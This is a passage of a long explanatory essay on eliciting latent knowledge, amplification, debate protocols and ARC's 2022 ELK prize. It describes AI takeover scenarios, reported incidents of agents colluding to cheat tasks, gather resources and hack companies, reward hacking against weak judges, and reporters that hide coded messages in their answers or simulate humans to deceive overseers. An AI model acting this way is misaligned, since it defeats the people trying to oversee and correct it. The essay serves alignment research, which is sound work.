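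The evidence from current systems is mixed. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a follow-up to the book of that name, describes groups of agents at OpenAI that worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. By July, agents had begun hacking other companies. These incidents are good evidence that AIs will gather influence when doing so helps with a task. They are weaker evidence that AIs have goals lasting years, because an agent could do all of this for a task that ends tomorrow.

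Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's essay for a newsletter on alignment research, thought the idea was important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works when it goes on for much longer than usual. He thought the same would probably be true of AI reasoning. In that case, the main reason to worry is that an AI might use its reasoning to pursue goals other than ours, so the problem is the more familiar one of making an AI that tries to do what people want.

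Shah has a point, because an AI that was really trying to help could act on its knowledge without explaining it, much as a good doctor acts on hunches. But developers would need good reason to believe it was trying to help, and grading its outputs can't provide one. An AI that is trying to help and one that behaves well only until it can take over may get the same scores in training. Christiano and colleagues observed that ELK has the same structure, because in both cases developers need a training method that favors an honest policy over another policy with an equal score. They expected techniques that solve one problem to help with the other. So Shah's framing probably doesn't make the problem easier to solve, though it does show how people might be safe without solving it, if training happens to produce AIs with good aims.

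### Who would build it, and who would stop it

People could avoid the danger by not building AIs that choose plans based on predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues considered this option for the SmartVault. They worried that such AIs would be very effective, which would give people strong incentives to build them, and that someone might deploy them despite the risks. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. A developer without rivals could reject every plan it didn't understand and lose only the benefits of those plans.

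The argument thus depends heavily on politics. Christiano noted in his discussion of strategy-stealing that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. By November 2026, he was publicly calling on AI labs to stop their work on better algorithms. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that the labs should pause this work until they can secure their models and research secrets.

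His estimates also depend on whether development slows down. He told Patel the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers move as fast as they can without precautions that slow them down. In a lecture that Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he said the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would sharply slow development and that the true figure was therefore lower, but even then he considered the risk exceptionally high.

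Stopping may be hard even for people who want to. Christiano thinks that if a lab built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that its techniques would leak. He also doubts that the labs would notice problems in time. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a further difficulty from his lectures. An AI that was resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government abusing AI. People might therefore fail to stop the AI because they can't find out what is going on, which is the same problem the argument started with.

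However, the last premise depends on human choices. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, with five things he wants legislation to include. Such proposals may fail. But if governments or companies did stop dangerous AIs, people could be safe for as long as the restraint lasted, even with inaccessible knowledge still unsolved.

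### How much of a solution would be enough

Even if safety requires a solution, people may not need to learn everything an AI knows. Christiano and colleagues used a deliberately silly example to explain where ELK might fit into a larger plan. In it, the best way to train extremely intelligent AIs is to reward them for baking delicious cakes. The resulting AI, Cakey, eventually stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10 forever.

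To avoid this, developers would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistance bake equally good cakes, to get Cakey's skills without training Cakey. The most useful instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". The developers would then use ELK to find out how the simulation corresponds to things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive. With that information, the assisted person would score possible futures, and the developers would train a new AI on the scores. Christiano and colleagues thought that ELK contained much of the difficulty of this plan, and that narrow elicitation, limited to plain questions, would be enough to carry it out.

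These answers were meant mainly to explain why a scene looks normal. If a camera shows a healthy person, the usual explanation is that a healthy person is there. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, or the person could be an actor under orders to look happy. The AI doesn't have to explain how the trick works, but it must not give the usual explanation when that explanation is false. The same goes for a chair secretly swapped for an identical one. An AI that thinks in terms of physical fields may not have a concept of "the same chair", but it would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

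The plan doesn't require answering questions that have no clear answer, such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry. As long as things are going well, it is obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so if that stops being obvious, something has already gone wrong.

That leaves the question of how such modest answers could guide an AI whose actions affect the distant future. Christiano and colleagues proposed to let people delegate the decision to their future selves, roughly as follows:

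1. A user considers the people she might become over the next day, depending on what the AI does. If it locks the door, she gets dinner. If it doesn't, she misses a meal. She asks the AI plain questions about each outcome and picks the person she would most like to hand her decisions to. Call this person H<sub>1</sub>.
2. H<sub>1</sub> chooses H<sub>2</sub> in the same way, H<sub>2</sub> chooses H<sub>3</sub>, and so on. None of these people has to exist yet, because the AI predicts what each of them would say.
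3. After many rounds, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person judges only what is close at hand, but later people may be wise enough to have sound opinions about the far future. The AI has to keep people safe and gather influence that they can use once they have made up their minds. It doesn't have to predict their opinions in any detail to work out that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to reason similarly about later copies of itself.

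The scheme assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while carrying out complicated plans, and that people are content for it to put off the big decisions. Small errors at each step could also add up to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues replied that people already live with this risk, because everyone's choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair answer for accidental errors, but it is less convincing if somebody causes them on purpose.

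A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world might show someone a carefully chosen ten-second advert. Five years later, the viewer sincerely decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and nothing in between would have looked wrong to him. Narrow elicitation would not expose the plot, because it can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that such subtle manipulation is outside the scope of narrow elicitation.

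Suppose an advert manipulates a viewer into thinking that a future full of paperclips would be good. One proposal is for an AI to compare him with the people he would have become if he had seen other adverts. He had no strong preference among the adverts beforehand, and after nearly all of the others he would have thought that future was bad. The AI could side with this majority of his possible selves without ever detecting the manipulation. But the majority can also be wrong. If people slowly went mad in any atmosphere slightly different from ours, most of their possible selves would be mad, and the AI would have to give extra weight to the familiar conditions in which people think clearly.

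This method also relies on knowing what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, which may take more than a solution to narrow ELK. Christiano and colleagues described the method as their best guess, and as plausible enough that they didn't want to rule out narrow approaches. Narrow elicitation may therefore be enough, but only if someone also solves the problem of subtle manipulation, which an AI seeking influence over people would have good reason to try.

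Even with a perfect way of scoring futures, an AI trained on the scores might do well in training because it has learned some other goal, then seek power once people deploy it. A harmless version of this occurred in the video game CoinRun, where an agent rewarded for getting a coin learned to run to the end of the level. Christiano and colleagues said their plan would not eliminate this risk, though they hoped progress on ELK would help with it.

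### Two hopes, and some others

The optimists Christiano and colleagues had in mind hoped either that eliciting knowledge would prove easy or that weaker AIs, whose work people can still follow, would help make AI safe before the problem became serious. Christiano and colleagues had not spoken to anyone who expected the problem to remain real and unsolved but was unconcerned.

To show what leaving the problem unsolved would mean, they imagined AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania. Nobody can tell whether the factory is making tiny drones that will kill everyone and then rewrite the world's data centres to record the maximum possible reward. People would have to trust the AIs anyway or stay in a permanent arms race with them.

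Their list comes from conversations up to 2021, so it doesn't rule out other positions. The premises suggest several. Someone might think that inaccessible facts will matter little in competition, or that governments will keep dangerous AIs from being built. Others hope to build powerful AI with a different design. *Inaccessible Information* attributes this kind of hope to MIRI, and *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* argues for understanding how a system works instead of searching for one that makes good predictions.

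Christiano's position in 2026 is a riskier form of the second hope. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AIs will find the answer while they are rapidly improving. But those AIs may become too capable for people to check their work.

The clearest candidate for a third hope is that AIs will turn out to be good, whether or not people can find out what they know. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the researcher David Dalrymple says he no longer considers global coordination on safe AI plausible. He thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AIs can recognise shared notions of good and form coalitions to defend them, and he now puts the chance of doom at 5%.

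This comes close to the position that nobody seemed to hold in 2021, although Dalrymple isn't proposing blind trust and still regards mathematically verified systems as essential. His hope depends on what AIs value, so it could come true even if people never learned to question them reliably. But people would still have to decide which AIs to trust, and an AI that had only learned to sound good might give the same answers as one with good values.

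## Why amplification, debate and AI-assisted science are said to fall short

People could decide more easily which AIs to trust if other AIs helped them check. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are all attempts to provide that help. In each, people and AIs break a hard task into easier ones until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge.

### How the three methods work

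*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification as a loop that starts when a person gets a question, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. She asks a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and she continues until she can put together an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict the answers that she and the copies produce together. At first it answers at random, so she gets no help and it learns only the easy answers she can give alone. She can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the model learns these too. The standard for a good answer comes from how she splits up questions and combines the replies, not from any outside measure.

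"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested amplification on five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question into easier ones, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real-world questions.

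Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses ratings instead of imitation. People rate an AI's work, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI learns to produce work with a high predicted rating. When the work becomes too hard for people to rate unaided, they get help from AIs already trained this way on easier tasks, such as checking the figures in a long report.

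*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, one AI might write a large piece of software while a second looks for faults. The second AI says a function returns the wrong value, and the first defends it by tracing each step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

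Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. The main difference is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from an AI with a stake in the result.

All three methods can make up for some human limitations. Many copies of a model can do in an hour what would take one person years, and can read far more than one person could. In 2020 Christiano credited amplification with addressing gaps between people and AIs in speed, size, experience and the sophistication of their algorithms. He had doubts about what would remain after these gaps closed.

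### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote a long critique of amplification in 2018, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan.

Yudkowsky doubted that a system made of trustworthy parts would itself be trustworthy. The philosopher John Searle had imagined an English speaker in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding the language. Yudkowsky took from this example that if the system as a whole understands something the person doesn't, the person's good intentions can't guide what the system does with that understanding.

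Yudkowsky imagined many people who each work for a single day and pass their results on. They know arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He thought they could do so only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood, in which case they couldn't tell whether the program was being used for good or evil.

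Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that a system goes wrong because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far intellectual work can be broken into parts, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

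Yudkowsky saw an advantage in imitating people. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would write only the kinds of programs that person would write. However, exactly imitating a person may be harder than surpassing them. Humans are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Developers might therefore need a dangerous superintelligence before they could make such a copy. A rough copy that passed for human wouldn't protect against harms that people can't detect.

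Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. He hoped that an overseer smarter than the model, with some insight into its reasoning, could tell when an action had a harmful side effect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and her helpers also inspect the model at intervals during training. Christiano's plan also needed ways to find situations where a model would behave badly. He wrote that if either part proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

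This concession was important because an overseer who can tell what a model knows about the effects of its own actions has solved much of the problem of inaccessible knowledge. Amplification was safe only if the overseer had that ability, so amplification could not be assumed to provide it.

Yudkowsky also recalled an earlier idea of training a million predictors and comparing them to catch the dishonest ones, which would make everything a million times slower. Christiano had become pessimistic about such schemes and thought even one that caused a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. He accepted that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate, but said other approaches to alignment faced them too. Overall, Yudkowsky thought amplification couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless developers already had an aligned superintelligence.

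### Errors that neither side can find

Debate started with a more encouraging result. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could use debate to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if this takes an extremely long time. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win. Some gave evasive answers, and others used a vague word early on and decided later what it had meant. The researchers dealt with the vague words by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, who doesn't know how the debate has gone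 since. (With human debaters, a teammate has to play the copy.)

But the researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but finding out which would mean learning something about the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist.

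A debater can build an argument like this for a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each claim the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

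An expert might recognise the RSA argument as a trick, but the physics arguments looked much like honest ones. The honest examples that Barnes and Christiano published already had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps, which the researchers considered unreasonable.

One reader suggested that the honest debater should argue that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious. Someone replying under the post agreed that this was the obvious next step, but said the reason for suspicion may be hard to justify. A physicist who has done hundreds of similar problems might feel that a certain way of setting up the problem will make things messy, but a judge without her experience can't check that feeling. The person replying concluded that debate is probably not very good at supervising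 knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

Amplification has an equivalent problem. Someone can break a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer, and it may be impossible to tell this from a good breakdown without working through all of it.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by exploring only a few of its branches. They came to think that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to check, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a human can follow may be far longer than the AI's own, so an AI might reach a conclusion quickly and still be unable to write out the human version.

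### Requiring robust arguments

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to how far off Bob's probability is, but only if she has the direction right.

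Alice can't gain an advantage from an error that neither she nor Bob can find. Suppose she hides one false subclaim among ten and can't tell which it is. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point.

Unfortunately, Bob's caution can also defeat honest arguments, so the theorem needs two assumptions to ensure that an honest Alice can win. She has to know the correct answer to every subquestion that may come up, and her breakdown has to be stable. This means that if every subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

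Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a number that should be small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. In contrast, an argument with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10. Each step might be only 10% likely to be wrong, yet it could still be certain that one of them is.

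Over *d* rounds, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on nearly all questions. If Bob plays well, a dishonest Alice's average score over many questions can't be much higher than this figure multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can't have many. This limit on dishonest play doesn't depend on stability. If the truth has no stable breakdown, the protocol rejects it. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to fix an error in an early version of the main theorem.

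*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random to debate next. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when most of the 99 do not. She must then be wrong about at least a quarter of the 66, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of her errors. If she relies on only 50 of the 99, an error about a single paper could change the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules don't allow the argument.

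Over *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions would expose a lie 99% of the time. Checking every branch would mean examining 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it can only ask human judges questions.

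These protocols make it much harder to win with a false argument, which matters a lot for safety, but they do less for the knowledge that worried Christiano. An AI that has picked up a pattern from millions of examples may be right without having any stable argument that a person could follow, so it can't win even if it is honest. The theorems also assume that the human's answer at the last step is correct. If a camera has been tampered with so well that no small piece of evidence looks wrong to a person, the proofs offer no protection.

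### Debate with real models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

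But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen unless developers restrict the players, and they acknowledge that short critiques may leave out things the judge needs to know. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the exploitation got worse.

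Debate has also helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. After reading a debate between AIs, they were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%, though guessing would have given 50%. People who heard from a single AI arguing for one answer didn't improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

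It is less clear how debate will fare as the gap between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. But all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game and report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

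Researchers can score experiments like these only if they know the answers, so the results are good evidence about whether debate helps a weak judge with checkable questions, but weak evidence about whether it helps with questions nobody can check.

### Learning by trial and error

Christiano's main doubt was that amplification and debate might not uncover what a model learns by trial and error, even if every debater were honest and every question were broken down soundly. Training keeps whatever internal features improve a model's predictions, whether or not anyone could have reasoned their way to them. He thought that even ordinary judgements about the near future, such as whether someone is being manipulated, may depend on such features. A person with a thousand helpers could keep splitting such a question into smaller ones without ever discovering those features.

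In 2021, Christiano and colleagues assumed that methods such as debate and amplification would provide capable, honest assistants, and asked whether the owners of the SmartVault could then train its reporter to tell the truth. They tried three ways of getting better training data and, for each one, looked for a case in which it would fail.

The first approach was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's answer gets it wrong, so training should push it towards honesty.

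A reporter could instead simulate a more careful observer who checks all 100. This reporter would match the operator's labels whenever the honest reporter does. But if the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will still report that all is well.

The second idea was to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so the operator's tricks, and therefore the labels, would draw on everything science could discover. A reporter that relied on what people used to believe would get these cases wrong.

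These methods fall short if training can discover things with less effort than science needs to explain them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, keeps any change that improves the predictions, while scientists make changes they can understand. There is no particular reason why both should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, training networks like AlphaFold might one day be the best way to learn biology, even if people knew nothing about the networks except that they predict well. Developers without the resources for assistants that could explain everything a network had learned would get a reporter that gives the answers the best-informed people would believe. It would miss any trick that relied on knowledge the assistants had not explained.

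It is hard to say how often this will matter. To spot tampering, people only need to know enough to notice that something is wrong with the camera, not everything the network knows about transistors, and the assistants could concentrate on what people need. The counterexample shows that this might require too many resources, but not that it usually will.

The third idea, imitative generalisation, was to let people benefit from gradient descent directly. Developers would consider many possible changes to how people picture the world. For each change, a model would learn how people who adopted it would make predictions with AI help. The developers would then search for the change that led to the best predictions, and the operator would use the improved picture to run the vault and label the data. People could use the new ideas without having to discover them. Christiano and colleagues considered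 this even more speculative than debate or amplification, but supposed for the sake of argument that it worked.

### When the concepts don't match

The search selects only for good predictions. It might find a picture of the world that adds transistors and keeps the concepts of diamonds and robbers unchanged, but the best predictor may not use those concepts at all. In that case, called ontology mismatch, people could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

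The usual example is an AI that models the world in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this useful for simple illustrations but thought such a deep difference about physics was not very likely. An AI could also work at a higher level than people do, for example by forecasting events from strange principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any one person believes. Christiano and colleagues were by far most worried about messier cases, in which much of a network's computation doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They pointed out that researchers looking inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but not a lot of the rest.

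They still saw a possible way forward. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, together with the software that turns it into video. Working out the program's rules ourselves might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. But once we had the program, we could watch it run and look for the part that corresponds to a diamond. The search might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. People could then use the match to train an honest reporter. But nobody could say how to recognise the right match in whatever program they were given, and a careless search could turn up a human simulator again.

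None of these methods guarantees honest answers regardless of how an AI thinks, which is the standard Christiano and colleagues set out to test. Whether they would fail on the AIs people build depends on facts about those AIs, including how far their concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether finding the right match made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%. At each step, failure also requires more of the AI. To fool the first reporter, an AI only has to use a trick that the observer overlooks, but once assistants have improved the labels, the trick must depend on knowledge beyond the best science developers have the resources to do.

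## What a counterexample on paper can show

Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI that fools the SmartVault's owners with a fact about transistors, and another that predicts video perfectly without any concept of a diamond, to see whether a training method would still work on them. Nobody has built either one. Much of the argument that known methods fail rests on imagined AIs like these, so its strength depends on what an imagined failure can show.

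### The builder and the breaker

ARC treats this research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an AI to answer honestly, and the breaker describes an AI for which that method might fail, including how the AI thinks and how people would label its training data. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in this case, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that training might produce instead. The builder can still argue that the breaker's AI is impossible, or that training would find the honest reporter. The breaker has to find another case if the argument holds up, and otherwise the builder needs a new method.

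The game can end in two ways. The builder might find a method that survives every attack anyone can think of, and developers would then test it on real models. Or the breaker might find a case that defeats every known method and makes people doubt that ELK can be solved at all.

Both players leave out most of the details at first. The breaker tries to defeat a whole category of methods at once, and the builder gets more specific only if the breaker finds this difficult. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof because she expects she could formalise it. If someone tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, it may not be a real counterexample.

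Christiano describes a case like this in *My research methodology* (2021). He had imagined an ontology mismatch in which an AI predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom. Then he noticed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail along with the rest of the world. He fixed the story by letting the AI use rougher rules that were still unfamiliar to people, and the original problem came back.

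### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win, because the AI may not know the right one. The breaker has to argue three things:

1. The AI understands the question. It is enough if the AI can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. Its answer is plainly wrong. The question is usually about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is not a borderline case.
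3. It knows that the answer is wrong. This is most convincing when the AI correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI plans to replace the diamond with a fake, correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and says the real diamond is still in the room. If the AI can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "room", the breaker has met all three conditions. But suppose people believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows it comes from a virus. A strange answer about miasma would not count against a training method, because the human idea is too vague for the answer to be plainly wrong.

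Christiano and colleagues insist on success in the worst case partly because they worry about timing. A method that depends on people outsmarting an AI could work while the AI is at human level and fail soon afterwards. Researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close, and then have too little time to replace the method.

They also think the worst case may be easier to work on. It is easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it usually behaves, and researchers can use very simple examples. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* says the only assumption simpler than the worst case is that the problem never comes up.

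### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, as long as it got past every counterexample that ARC had already listed. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, though it had already considered most of the approaches. It sorted about 90% of them into families according to the counterexamples that defeat them.

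The most popular family of winning proposals grew out of a simpler idea. A human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary a lot, and the owners would still learn nothing from them about the diamond.

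The improved version rewards the reporter for answers that help a second AI perform some task. Most often, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Honest answers should help, since knowing that a thief has the diamond reveals a good deal about what the predictor is calculating. Random stories shouldn't help much if the second AI has too little computing power to work backwards from the story to the state that produced it.

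However, the reporter can hide messages in its answers. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" mean the same thing to the owners, but the two AIs could use one for 0 and the other for 1. The reporter can also hide messages in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the owners ask 20 such questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. An honest answer carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so all 20 carry at most about 1.6 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages. The second AI would do better with the code than with the truth, so the reward would favour the dishonest reporter.

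ARC thought hidden channels like these were essentially always available, so proposals with no defence against them got an honourable mention at most. Other entrants defended against them by stripping out the wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. If one answer is that a robber walked in at noon, for example, another can't be that the door stayed locked all day. The reporter would then have to hide its message in an entire consistent story, which might take far more computation.

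The harder counterexample is a reporter that does this by picking, from all the possible worlds that fit the video, one whose details encode the message. It could make up what is happening on the dark side of the moon, since that doesn't affect its other answers. The owners can avoid this by not asking about the moon. But once tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts about the room itself undetermined, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter would then have an incentive to encode part of the message in its answer to the question the owners care about most.

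Computing such a code may not be practical. ARC described some situations in which it would be, but acknowledged that this was a substantive extra assumption. It awarded prizes to the proposals that made the assumption necessary.

These are the main families, with the best award that ARC gave to each:

| Proposal | How it could fail | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter picks a random story that fits the video | Mention |
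| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | The reporter is a scrambled human simulator | Mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides messages in a consistent story | Prize |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | Honest answers may change suddenly too | Prize |
| Limit which parts of the predictor the reporter can use | It may take fewer parts to see what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
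| Compress the predictor's state first | The best compression may work by simulating people | Prize |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor, then check the results | The reporter recognises the edit and acts out the expected results | Prize |
| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor starts to think in a completely new way | Prize |

Sam Marks proposed the penalty on sudden changes. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing the diamond in place. He tries ten times, putting the screen up twice as fast each time, and on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that all is well, although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. An honest reporter has no reason to change its answer. But to apply the penalty, developers have to measure how much the world has changed,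 and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's state has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its state but greatly change the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

The proposal to train a sequence of reporters resembles a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest. When the predictor is simple, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Developers can then improve the predictor in small steps, hoping that updating an honest reporter is always easier than turning it into a human simulator. But the predictor might develop a second way of modeling the world alongside the first. In the Game of Life, it could start by tracking individual cells and later learn to track the patterns that move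 across the grid. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation as soon as the second method had any influence, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and give the answers people expect about the rest.

### Counterexamples that need something more

A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning. Developers could look for one by training another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal calculations. If the predictions are too accurate, the reporter is probably a human simulator, and developers can penalise it.

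ARC's counterexample is a scrambled simulator that gives the same answers as the original but whose parts nobody can reuse. Cryptographers call a strong form of this scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation, and ARC noted that many people consider it plausible. It is unrelated to the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate. The counterexample doesn't depend on the strong form, because simpler scrambling would defeat every proposal ARC received. But it requires the scrambled simulator to be simpler and faster than an honest reporter.

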